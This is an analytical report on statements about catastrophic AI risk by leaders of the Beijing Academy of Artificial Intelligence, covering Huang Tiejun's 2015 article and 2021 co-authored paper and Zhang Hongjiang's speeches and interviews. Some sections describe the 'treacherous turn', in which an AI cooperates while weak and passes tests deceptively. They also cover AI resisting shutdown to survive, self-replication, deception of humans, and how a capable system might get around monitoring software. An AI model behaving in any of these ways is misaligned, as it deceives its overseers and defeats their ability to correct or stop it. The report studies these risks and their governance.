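# What leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have said about catastrophic AI risk

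## The institute, its leaders and how to read what they say

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that builds large models, meaning neural networks trained on so much data that a single one can do many different tasks. The Beijing authorities set it up in 2018. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, has said that AI could lead to human extinction. Its present chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. BAAI has continued to build models. The chairmen's warnings could be candid, hypocritical or political, and their words alone rarely show which. The interpretation depends largely on what kind of body BAAI is, because a chairman who warns of extinction might be speaking for the state, for a laboratory or only for himself.

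### What BAAI is and who has led it

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with the minister of science and technology and the city's mayor present. According to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018), a notice from Peking University, the institute was under the "direction and support" of the city government and the city's Haidian district. The ministry, universities and companies also supported it, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), a newsletter report on the institute's first big conference. BAAI says its founding members include leading AI companies, universities and research institutes.

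The Wire China, a news magazine, calls BAAI "state-run", which is fair about its origins but leaves out much of how it works now. Wang Zhongyuan, the present director, described its structure in *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026), an interview with 贝壳财经, the finance desk of the newspaper Beijing News. A director runs the institute under a council, and companies that grew out of BAAI bring it new research money. Wang likened the early BAAI to the early OpenAI, which was also a non-profit. OpenAI later became a business, whereas BAAI hands a project over to the market once a company could run it better. Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known model developers, came out of BAAI in this way. BAAI's leaders answer to city officials, depend on friends in industry and, in Huang's case, hold a university chair, and any of these ties could affect what they say about risk.

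The chairman (理事长) heads the institute's council, and the director (院长) runs the institute. Translators render 院长 as director, dean or president. The Wire China's entry on Huang, for example, lists him as "Dean" in one line and "former president" in the next, for the same job.

Zhang Hongjiang was BAAI's founding chairman. He had earlier helped to start Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and run the software firm Kingsoft from 2011 to 2016, according to *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*, a page in the online directory labindex. A conference biography from December 2023, SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), lists him as BAAI's chairman, a partner in a venture capital firm, an adviser to the investment company Carlyle and a director of three listed companies. It is unclear when he stepped down as chairman. Wasil and Durgin (2024) still gave him the title in *US-China perspectives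 on extreme AI risks and global governance*, but the *Visiting Professor* page of Tsinghua AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University, puts his chairmanship in the past tense. Readers may therefore want to check how he was introduced when he made any statement from 2024 onward.

Huang Tiejun, a professor of computer science at Peking University, was director from the founding until February 2024, when Wang succeeded him, according to labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*. Huang was chairman by June 2026, when 贝壳财经's video report *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026) included interviews with both men under their present titles. Wang came to BAAI from the internet industry and was still director at the end of November 2026, when he spoke to 贝壳财经. A few days earlier, he spoke to a group of reporters, whose questions appear in 东方财富网's *对话智源研究院王仲远* (2026).

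This report counts a statement as a BAAI leader's if the speaker held one of the two offices when he made it, or was then a senior scientist of the institute and spoke as one. Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Liu Zhiyuan and Wang He all worked on BAAI projects, but they then founded companies and now speak as founders, so their current statements don't count. Ma Weiying once directed BAAI's centre for health computing, according to Tsinghua AIR, where he has since become chief scientist. Wasil and Durgin quote Yi Zeng, who works on AI ethics, as the director of a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Remarks he makes under that title are attributed to the academy, whatever other posts he may hold. The surname Zhang is not enough to identify a BAAI leader, since Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Bo, who also speak often about AI risk, are both at Tsinghua.

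Huang's writing from before November 2018 also doesn't count as a statement by a BAAI leader. It is good evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't show what a BAAI director was willing to say in office.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (通用人工智能), is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, but speakers define it differently. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an American congressman, added at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) hearing that AGI also acts without human intervention. Wang told 贝壳财经 that recent models already have AGI-level ability in programming, mathematics and science, but that this is AGI of the digital world, and that machines able to cope with the physical world are still a long way off. Huang forecast in 2024 that in twenty years AI would perceive the world as people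 do and be able to do anything they can. The forecast appears in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior researchers. Much of the apparent two-decade gap between Wang and Huang comes from their different definitions of AGI.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Wasil and Durgin quote US Senate testimony in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described one way this could happen. Someone gives a system a goal that implies keeping itself in operation, which in effect gives it a survival objective. If the goal is also badly specified, and the system is powerful enough to exploit the flaw, the damage could be severe and there may be few chances to repair it.

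Existential risk (生存风险) is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Loss of control over AI is one possible cause of such an outcome, but either can happen without the other. People could lose control of a trading program without anyone dying, and a terrorist might threaten everyone with a virus engineered with the help of an AI that stayed under his control. Catastrophic risk is the broader term and covers any harm on the scale of a society or the world.

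The word *anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble in translation because it means both safety, in the sense of protection against accidents, and security, in the sense of protection against attack or disorder. Wasil and Durgin print extracts from a 2024 standard for generative AI that show how much the word covers. The Chinese standards committee that drafted it, TC260, told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The committee also listed content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main *anquan* risks, and told companies to suspend users who keep asking for illegal or "unhealthy" material. BAAI also uses the word for household hazards. According to 东方财富网, the institute's November 2026 white paper on robots covers wet laundry dripping onto a power socket and water too hot to hand to a child. So a BAAI leader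 who calls for more work on AI *anquan* may be thinking of rogue machines, censorship or household accidents, and readers can't tell which unless he names the harm.

### Three ways to read a warning

If a leader of the institute names extinction as the risk, the simplest reading is that he believes it. Chinese researchers read the same papers as their foreign colleagues, and Logogram points out that many of the younger ones follow the same arguments online, so it would be odd if none of them were worried.

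Another possibility is that he is conforming to an official line. Logogram grants that a prominent figure in China sometimes repeats a message whether or not he agrees with it, and that prudent people keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with the party's guidelines. But the essay also describes considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet made up its mind, and there an expert's choice of subject is some evidence of what he thinks. Conformity is therefore a strong explanation when a speaker repeats the wording of a recent official document, but a weak one when no such document existed.

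The warnings may also be a way to gain status. Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and considers this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. It rejects the cruder theory that the warnings are staged to persuade foreigners that China is being careful, because most of the statements it gathers are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many come from talks that were given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

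The argument is a good one against the idea of a staged performance. It is weaker against positioning in general, since a reputation for foresight is useful in Beijing too. BAAI has also used its safety work to defend itself abroad at least once. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the institute on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named there. BAAI protested that its research was open to all and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). This does not mean that its leaders joined the dialogues for that purpose, but it does show that taking part was useful to BAAI whatever they believed.

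These readings can all be true of the same person. A scientist may believe in the danger, notice that the government has begun to permit talk of it, and enjoy the invitations that follow. When reading a statement, it helps to ask how much of it the scientist would still say without the permission and the invitations.

### Four tests

Audience is the easiest thing to check. A warning given in English at an international meeting is equally consistent with belief and with positioning, so it is weak evidence for either. The same warning given in Chinese, to students or engineers who might prefer to hear about progress, is harder to explain as foreign relations. The best evidence of belief is a speaker who gives the same message in both settings. If he talks about extinction abroad but only about opportunity at home, that strongly suggests the warnings are meant for foreign audiences.

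The date of a statement is often more informative. Fear of advanced AI became a respectable public subject around 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and the Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative the same year. Someone who raised the subject well before then was not following the fashion or that document. Huang clearly did raise it earlier. Logogram traces his interest in machines that outstrip the human brain to a 2015 article, and he co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021. But the 2015 article was mostly hopeful, and Huang left open whether people would meet "angels or devils", so its date can show that the interest was his own but not that he always feared such machines.

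A statement about AI risk is better evidence of a leader's views when acting on it would require him to give something up. A call for a pause, for example, would require the most from a laboratory that is about to train the kind of model in question. In 2023, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign researchers, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If the head of a laboratory backs such a figure, outsiders can hold him to it. The political risk of speaking is harder to judge, because the limits on speech in China are vague and can change. This also makes silence poor evidence, since a leader who never mentions extinction may be unworried or merely careful.

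People often judge warnings first by whether the speaker's conduct matches them, and BAAI does not do especially well on this test. Logogram observes that Huang's calls to speed up defences match no practical allocation of resources at BAAI, which has not been a major producer of safety research. It contrasts him with Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a great deal of it. The comparison is informative, but it does not show that Huang is insincere. Many people who build AI say that it is dangerous and that careful people should therefore be the ones to build it. As chairman rather than director, Huang may also have less say over the budget than his title suggests. The mismatch is better evidence that the warnings do not govern what BAAI does than that he does not mean them. The dates and audiences of his statements are usually better guides to his sincerity.

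### Is there a Chinese discussion at all?

All this assumes that BAAI's leaders are part of a wider Chinese conversation about extreme risk, and people in Washington have doubted that there is one. At the select committee's hearing on 25 June 2025, Dusty Johnson, a congressman, asked Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, whether too much attention to safety might slow the United States down. Mahnken said it absolutely might. He worried that Americans would become too preoccupied with everything that could happen, and suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks".

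He called it a suspicion and offered no evidence. Wasil and Durgin had published evidence against it the year before. They started with the Chinese term for AGI, used it to find related terms such as those for existential risk and alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), and searched for public statements by officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version. They used a similar method for the United States.

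The Chinese half of Wasil and Durgin's paper includes several warnings about AI. Scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which it keeps improving itself, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a network security specialist in Guangzhou, wrote of systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Ya-Qin Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology and wondered whether humanity would have been better off never discovering uranium. Wasil and Durgin also list BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang among the main signatories of a 2024 statement on catastrophic and existential risks.

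The compilation has a serious limit as a record of opinion, which it acknowledges. It collects statements that acknowledge extreme risk or threats to safety and security, does not aim to be systematic, and leaves aside the debate over how likely such risks are. It therefore cannot show how many Chinese scientists share the worry, how many dismiss it, or how many have never considered it. Even the paper's cautious remark that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars are concerned about existential risk goes a little beyond what the method can support, since nobody counted the scholars who are not concerned. The paper also dates from 2024 and covers only what people were prepared to say in public.

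Mahnken's suspicion, taken literally, was that the conversation did not exist, so a few real examples are enough to refute it, even if they come from a selective search. Logogram, which quotes his remark, attributes the general assumption to people who do not read Chinese and calls it "quite silly". It is harder to dismiss the weaker doubt that the conversation exists but makes no difference to the people who decide what China builds. The TC260 standard is some evidence against this, since a body that writes national standards included deception and self-replication in an official text. But much of that document concerns forbidden content, and its instruction to be cautious falls short of limiting what a laboratory may train.

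## Huang Tiejun's papers on machines that surpass humans

On 7 January 2015, well before BAAI existed, the book newspaper *China Reading Weekly* published Huang's article on whether people could build a "super brain", a machine that surpasses the human brain. In 2021, as BAAI's director, he and six co-authors published a paper on how to guard against such a machine. Both pieces start from the idea that machines could improve themselves until they far surpass people. In 2015 Huang thought this would be mostly good. The 2021 paper ends with the warning of an "inevitably" catastrophic result that Wasil and Durgin credited to scientists at Peking University.

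### The superbrain article of 2015

According to Logogram, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine as intelligent as a person, because engineers could approximate the brain either physically, in hardware, or virtually, in a simulation. The argument is that if the brain is a physical object whose parts do particular jobs, then devices that do the same jobs with the same connections should think too, and nobody would first have to work out what intelligence is. The practical difficulty is how much detail the copy needs and whether anyone can measure a brain that finely, so a person could agree that no law of nature forbids the copy and still doubt that anyone will make one.

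A copy would only equal the original, so Huang needed further reasons to expect machines to surpass humans. One was that electronic devices can be better than biological ones. Logogram explains that many sensors are already more precise than human senses, and that computing parts can in principle be smaller and faster than neurons. Machines can also run indefinitely without rest, work together in any number and learn from a growing amount of data. Finally, they can redesign themselves. This matters most because a machine that keeps improving its own design keeps extending its lead, rather than holding the fixed lead that speed and endurance provide.

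Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity would escape its bodily limits and merge into an "even more magnificent" evolution. He conceded that he might be too optimistic. His method is to copy the human brain, and an accurate copy might well be narrow-minded too. It is also unclear how much of humanity would be left after the merger, and someone who values people as they are could reasonably describe it as the end of humanity.

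He also wrote that, given the exponential growth of technology, people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He was predicting that the question would be settled by then, not that AGI would arrive. By Logogram's account, his date for AGI has stayed near 2045 throughout. For much intellectual work, the question has been settled. It would now be odd to deny that machines can outdo people in programming or mathematics, though the physical world, as Wang Zhongyuan says, is different. Still, this was a good forecast for January 2015, more than a year before a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players.

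Huang was less right about how such machines would be built. Engineers made today's strongest systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, not by mapping a brain, and the systems run on digital chips. Of the advantages he listed, the growing stock of data mattered far more than copying the brain. He seems to have changed his mind. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, an interview under the heading "The Path to AGI Has Been Found", he discusses Emu3, a BAAI model that handles several kinds of data by predicting what comes next in a sequence.

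### Who wrote the 2021 paper, and for whom

The later paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), is by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, in that order. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the most senior, so Huang's position as sixth of seven suggests that he supervised more than he drafted. He was BAAI's director at the time, but the address on the paper is Peking University's.

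The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* through a consulting project on the *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development of new-generation AI. The paper's intended readers were probably planners as much as researchers. The academy's journal received the manuscript on 7 April 2021 and put it online on 1 June, according to the journal's page for the paper. It appeared eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so it could not have been a response to the public alarm of 2023.

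Liu and colleagues complain that Chinese academics and companies concentrate on developing AI and pay little attention to the safety of AGI, and that China lags behind foreign research in this area. The complaint is some evidence of real concern, though researchers everywhere also point to gaps when they want funding to fill them.

Their introduction also describes a disagreement among Chinese scientists over whether to build AGI at all. In January 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua wrote in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that mainstream researchers were not pursuing AGI, and he advised against active work on it because of the dangers. Huang replied in the next issue that people cannot stay content with weak AI and that nothing can stop the evolution of intelligence, according to Liu and colleagues' summary. They conclude from this dispute that researchers and programmers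 need safeguards and a code of conduct. That follows if Huang is right that AGI will come anyway, but they never argue against Zhou's advice not to pursue it.

### Three sources of danger

Liu and colleagues define AGI as a single set of systems that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each. They then add consciousness, values and a view of the world, and imagine a possible "machine with a soul". Most engineers now use AGI for a level of ability and leave open whether the machine has a mind. The addition is less strange in Chinese because the term in the paper's title, 强人工智能, literally means "strong artificial intelligence", and in philosophy strong AI has long meant a machine that really has a mind.

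They trace the danger to three sources. The first is models that nobody can explain. Their example is a medical system running on a neurocomputer, a machine whose circuits imitate neurons and pass signals as spikes. Doctors could estimate from statistics how often its diagnoses are right, but they couldn't tell which facts about a patient led to a particular diagnosis, or whether noise in the signal had changed it. Someone who found the right kind of noise might exploit this weakness.

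Algorithms and hardware can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for the hardware to store, and the Wall Street "flash crash", in which a false assumption led to badly wrong share prices. They also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is in wide use. These are sensible worries, but they apply to any important software, and neither accident involved anything close to AGI.

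The remaining source is the "uncontrollability" of autonomous consciousness. People can control the first version of a system that develops itself, but the system can then write the rules for its own development, perhaps far more efficiently than people could. After enough rounds, people can no longer understand it. Liu and colleagues add that such a machine could gradually take over human activities, and that people would have to decide whether it was legally a conscious subject or somebody's property.

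Logogram points out that the three sources roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it working in unexpected conditions) and specification (giving it the right aims). The first two match well, but consciousness matches specification less closely, because a machine with no inner life can still have the wrong aims.

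### How the argument reaches catastrophe

The paper's assessment of these risks has three headings, capability, motivation and behaviour. It contains no scale, threshold or measurement, so nobody could use it to score an actual system. Its value is that it supplies most of the argument for the famous conclusion, which Liu and colleagues never set out in one place. Put together, the argument runs like this:

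1. Computers will at some point be able to design intelligence themselves.
2. They will then replace people in AI research and improve themselves until they far exceed human understanding.
3. People cannot guarantee that programs written by an AI are reliable, and can barely see how such programs reach their decisions.
4. An AI that is conscious and better than people at everything may stop obeying them.
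5. Its good behaviour in early tests does not show that it will behave well later.
6. So if an intelligence explosion happens and people have not prepared for it, the result will be catastrophic.

Liu and colleagues describe the turning point with an image borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, human abilities form a landscape where the highest ground is the tasks hardest for a computer, and the sea level marks what computers can already do. The water keeps rising, and the turning point comes when it covers the ability to design AI.

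The claim about disobedience comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Liu and colleagues cite several times. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom says the early cooperation can be strategic, because a weak machine with hostile aims has good reason to act like a friendly one. Liu and colleagues leave out this explanation when they introduce the term, and say only that it becomes hard to know whether a superior machine will keep taking orders.

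The paper returns to this point when it discusses behaviour. It compares people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee, except that this agent can use its own analysis and knowledge to work out different strategies for different situations. A loyal system and a disloyal one waiting for its chance would pass the same early tests, so passing them cannot show which kind of system it is. Tests can still catch systems that are incompetent or bad at hiding their disloyalty, but good laboratory results are weak evidence about how a much more capable successor would behave.

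Even if all of this is true, the first five steps show only that people could not be sure a superintelligent machine was safe, not that it would be dangerous or that disaster is certain. Bostrom fills this gap by claiming that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If so, a machine whose goals nobody has chosen carefully is likely to come into conflict with people. Liu and colleagues state neither claim, so a reader who has not seen these claims elsewhere has little reason to accept the word "inevitably".

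The rest of the paper is also more cautious than that word. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that people "might" face significant risks, and later call it a reasonable conjecture that a superintelligence may betray humanity. The word "default" qualifies their conclusion, since it means what happens if nobody intervenes. They also ask for a "controlled intelligence explosion" with carefully chosen starting conditions, which would make no sense if they thought disaster was unavoidable. Here too they follow Bostrom closely. He opens his chapter on the control problem by asking how to avert catastrophe as the default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and whether people could set its initial conditions to get a particular result or at least an acceptable one. The best-known sentence in the paper is therefore better evidence that Liu and colleagues had read and accepted Bostrom than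 that they had reached his conclusion independently.

### Remedies that conflict with one another

Liu and colleagues propose some remedies for the research stage and others for when AGI is in use. They say researchers should learn to explain their models, restrict the system's underlying values, and agree on technical standards. Because a network that represents values would be too complex to constrain directly, they would attach explicit rules to the separate network that chooses actions. Monitoring software would track those actions over time and interrupt any that violated the approved values.

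That method judges a machine by its behaviour, and they have just warned that such methods may fail. Stopping a bad action as it happens is easier than predicting one years ahead from a test, but it works only if the monitor can recognise the harm in time and the machine cannot get around the monitor. Both are doubtful for a system beyond human understanding.

Liu and colleagues argue for standards largely on grounds of efficiency. Common building blocks and training frameworks, they say, would make it easier to move models between machines and to speed them up with special chips. They also say AGI should be put to use only if its safety is guaranteed, and they want clear standards for that guarantee, but they don't propose developing AGI more slowly. They call for more training of specialists and for international cooperation in AGI research.

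For the stage at which AI surpasses people, they take four methods of "motivation selection" from Bostrom:

- *Direct specification* gives the machine rules or a goal. The rules would have to define words such as "harm" and "human" correctly at the first attempt. A goal such as making people smile could lead the machine to stimulate their facial muscles.
- *Domesticity* gives it modest ambitions, so that it keeps its own activity within set limits.
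- *Augmentation* starts with an agent that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent, though the motives may not survive the change.
- *Indirect normativity* gives it a procedure for working out the right standards, instead of the standards themselves.

Liu and colleagues don't choose between these and move on to loading human values into the machine. They suggest evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score well. They say reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could also help it build up values as it solves problems. In the next paragraph they say that human values are the product of a long evolution that would be extremely hard to reproduce, and that the mechanism suits only whole-brain emulation, a complete simulation of a human brain. Logogram objects to this sudden turn and finds the discussion closer to a ramble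 than a serious research proposal. The criticism is fair. For the point about emulation, Liu and colleagues cite Huang's own 2015 article, so they are presenting the copied brain, which he once proposed as a way to surpass humanity, as a way to keep machines humane.

Their use of "consciousness" is more confusing. They say autonomous consciousness (自主意识) is what makes AGI uncontrollable, but their remedies include research that would let AGI "learn to learn" and produce autonomous consciousness, the same term in Chinese, as humans do. Logogram suggests that in the discussion of risks the term means a machine's awareness of its situation and its ability to scheme, while in the remedies it means something like the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples. This is probably the most charitable reading. The main argument would be clearer without the word, because an agent needs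 only goals and the ability to plan to mislead its principal.

Liu and colleagues expect meta-learning, or learning to learn, to make models easier to explain. Logogram replies that a general mechanism for learning might be more abstract than a specialised one, and so harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues also want AGI to acquire new knowledge automatically, yet their conclusion says that it should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. These statements seem to contradict each other, but the Chinese sentence in the conclusion begins with "as regards the privacy of human society", so the limit may apply only to personal information. That reading removes most of the conflict, but the rule would then do almost nothing to prevent the intelligence explosion described in the paper's next sentence.

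### One author among seven

The paper shows that by the spring of 2021 BAAI's director had put his name to an argument that AGI could end in catastrophe, and readers can check its reasoning, which is rarely possible with a conference remark. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly he believed the argument, since a co-author usually accepts a text as a whole and may not agree with every sentence. Even the passages that sound most like Huang, those on the neurocomputer, may not be his. The neurocomputer was his long-standing interest, but Yu Zhaofei, the fifth author, had written about it with him in 2019. In pieces he wrote alone, Huang sounds keener on machines that surpass humans. In 2015 he mostly looked forward to the superbrain, and in his 2018 reply to Zhou he argued against stopping at weak AI.

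## Zhang Hongjiang's speeches and interviews on extinction risk

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, gave his best-known warning in a keynote on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting at the state guesthouse in Beijing. The Development Research Center of the State Council, a research body under China's cabinet, hosted the forum, and one of the centre's deputy directors chaired the session.

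*人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) is a summary of the event by its organiser, the China Development Research Foundation, and not a transcript. A writer from a publishing house drafted it, and the foundation's staff checked it. Sentences that begin "Zhang Hongjiang thinks" alternate with others that could be his words or the writer's. The summary is therefore good evidence for the order of his argument but weaker evidence for any single phrase.

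### From shared learning to extinction

Most of the speech was about opportunity. Zhang described robots with a large model for a brain. When told to pick an extinct animal out of a pile of toys, such a robot works out that it should take the dinosaur. He also proposed a "new Moore's law" for AI, in which models advance by a generation every one or two years, while the cost of training falls to a quarter every eighteen months and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. He then said that the risks of AGI might even include human extinction.

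Zhang's case starts from an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who began to warn about them in 2023. Digital systems can learn from one another and pass on what they have learned to the next system. If one copy of a program learns something, engineers can give the result to every other copy, whereas people have to teach each other slowly and each generation starts again. The summary loosely calls this an advantage in "efficiency", but the advantage is in learning and not in energy use, since a brain runs on far less electricity than a data centre.

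Zhang then described human learning ability as roughly a gently rising straight line and machine learning ability as an exponential curve, which multiplies by the same factor in each period. An exponential curve like this eventually overtakes any straight line. If people start at 100 and gain one point a year, while machines start at 1 and double every year, machines are ahead by the seventh year, at 128 to 107. Starting a hundred times lower would delay this by only about seven years. The conclusion therefore depends little on how far behind machines start, but heavily on their growth continuing. Zhang gave no measurement of "learning ability" in the speech to show that it would.

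In a panel discussion that spring, Zhang did give a good example of machines overtaking people. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Kasparov expected machines to greatly help human players, but machines now play without needing human help. Chess is a narrow case, but since 2024 machines have also overtaken most specialists in mathematics and programming, so this part of Zhang's argument looks stronger now than when he made it.

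After the curves cross, Zhang said, new machines will take over the work of old machines and people will not get it back. He thought the most frightening result would be self-improving systems rather than unemployment, and that they would create "deep" risks for humanity. Even after the curves cross, people still decide how fast the machines get better, and can in principle stop, until the machines can improve themselves. He called for decisive action from that day on, with red lines, better governance, more safety technology and, above all, cooperation between countries.

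The argument has much the same gap as Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. It shows that machines may surpass people and then take charge of their own progress, but not why they would harm anyone. Children often surpass their parents without harming them. Zhang may have given a reason that the summary left out, but his published remarks contain nothing close to one until 2026.

The forum addresses both Chinese and foreign audiences, so it is an imperfect test of whether a speaker says the same things at home as abroad. Its organisers say it serves decision-making by the central leadership and also signals China's openness to foreigners. But they printed Zhang's warning of extinction in Chinese twice, which makes it hard to dismiss as something he said only for visitors. It also suggests that he took little political risk, since a foundation tied to a government research centre published the warning.

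### The panel with The Intellectual

Zhang repeated the warning within weeks at a public discussion in Beijing hosted by The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit that publishes on science and policy. He appeared with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) contains a full English translation. It was mostly machine-translated, and a person checked it only for obvious mistakes, so small points of wording may be wrong, but the sentence containing the warning closely matches the Chinese summary of the keynote.

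The moderator, the biologist Zhou Zhonghe, had asked about the safety of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. After answering, Zhang turned to safety spending. He said he had been surprised to hear, at a closed-door meeting on AI, that 95% of research and development spending on equipment for nuclear power plants goes to safety. Shouldn't the AI field spend 10% or 15% on safety, he asked, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction?"

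Zhang was the only one of the three panellists to bring up extinction, and nobody had asked him about it. All three had attended an international meeting on AI safety in Beijing that month and helped draft its statement, so they had heard the same arguments and were equally free to repeat them. Xue spoke of misuse and of a global system to control risk, and Li spoke mainly of business and research. Zhang's remark is better evidence of his own opinion than the keynote is, because an official line or the mood after the meeting should have affected the other two as well.

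The 95% figure is poorly supported. Zhang said he believed it was correct but did not say who had calculated it. He retold the story in a September 2026 interview with the financial news outlet Yicai. According to the Chinese text, 第一财经's *专访张宏江* (2026), he recalled that at the first International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting, held in Oxford in 2023, a professor from the University of California, Berkeley asked what share of nuclear research money goes to safety. This was probably the closed-door meeting he had mentioned on the panel. In this version, though, it is the journalist who guesses 95%, and Zhang goes on to talk about Chernobyl.

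Even a correct figure would be hard to apply to AI. Engineers have known for decades how to get electricity from a reactor, so it would not be surprising if most of the remaining research were about preventing accidents, whereas AI developers are still finding out what their product can do. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach 15% by relabeling work it already does. The comparison is still useful for asking why an industry whose leaders talk about extinction should spend a smaller share on safety than one whose worst accidents are regional.

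Zhang Hongjiang's figure of 10% or 15% is surprisingly low for someone making that comparison. Several Chinese experts had proposed shares in late 2023, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua suggested 10% of capital, another proposal was for at least a fifth of researchers, and a group that included Xue Lan supported a third of AI research and development. These are shares of different things, so they aren't exactly comparable, but Zhang Hongjiang's figure is near the bottom. He posed it as a question and didn't say who should enforce it or what BAAI was spending. It reads as a starting proposal that a company might accept, rather than his estimate of what would make AI safe.

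### Open models and certificates

Asked about open models, Zhang said that safety problems are inevitable whether or not a developer publishes its model, but that outsiders can check an open one more easily. He also agreed with Xue that openness helps a field while researchers are still exploring. The argument is sound but incomplete. Outsiders who have a model can run tests that its developer did not think of or did not want to publish. But having the files does not let them know why the model behaves as it does, and people who want to remove its safeguards have the files too.

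By September 2026 Zhang was stressing the risks of openness. He told 第一财经 that models with open weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easy to adjust and so carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, since the same access helps both people who inspect a model and people who misuse it. But the change in emphasis is notable, because the later remark fits less well than his 2024 praise for openness with the institute's defense of its research as open to all.

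He also said on the panel that any AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release. Certification would matter most for open models, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. It would do less about the danger he described at the forum, because a system could improve itself inside a laboratory long before anyone applied for a certificate. The incident that alarmed him most in 2026 happened during testing.

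### Faster and more dangerous

In the same discussion Zhang defended the scaling law, the observation that models get predictably better as developers add data, computing power and size. Zhou raised Yann LeCun's view that training on text alone cannot reach human intelligence. Zhang said he might offend someone, but that people who expected the method to reach its limits soon were not real practitioners. He said those "on the front line" believed in scaling. He also found it reasonable for Sam Altman of OpenAI to seek seven trillion dollars for chips, if models were to grow a thousandfold.

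He then argued with Li about what China should build. Li saw good opportunities in applications, where Chinese internet companies had done well before, and thought that small specialised models would often be cheaper and good enough. Zhang warned against assuming that this earlier success would repeat itself. He said a company that relies on a specialised model scoring 70 points must always fear a general model that scores 90 and can also do everything else. He said translation software had died when ChatGPT came out. He wanted Chinese researchers to move from following to leading.

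Zhang's excitement about large models is consistent with his fear of extinction. Someone who expects scaling to continue has reason for both, while someone who thinks it will soon run out has little reason to fear extinction from large models. His advice was less consistent. He wanted his country to compete for the most general and capable systems, which he considered the most dangerous. He proposed devoting 10% or 15% of the effort to safety research, but he did not suggest that anyone slow down while that research caught up.

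### Deception and self-replication

Three months later, Zhang gave an interview to the Financial Times. The headline of *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (27 June 2024) quotes him as saying "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". The newspaper introduced him as one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards and said his key demand was international collaboration.

The words "be able to" make this rule very strict, because they forbid the ability to deceive people as well as the act. A developer could try to train a model not to deceive, but removing the ability is much harder, since a model that can write a convincing villain or guess what a customer wrongly believes already has most of what it needs to deceive. Taken literally, the rule might forbid the general systems that Zhang wants China to build. He more likely meant that people must be able to rely on what a system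 tells them, especially about itself. That matters for every other safeguard, since people can't rely much on a certificate if the model can behave well just for the examiner.

Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024), a summary by a financial data company, paraphrases more of the interview. Zhang warned of existential risks from systems that can copy and improve themselves, and said that dealing with these risks required cooperation, particularly between China and the United States. He praised Britain for holding an intergovernmental summit on AI in 2023. Copying adds a danger that the keynote had not mentioned, because people may not be able to find and switch off every copy of a program that has spread itself across many machines.

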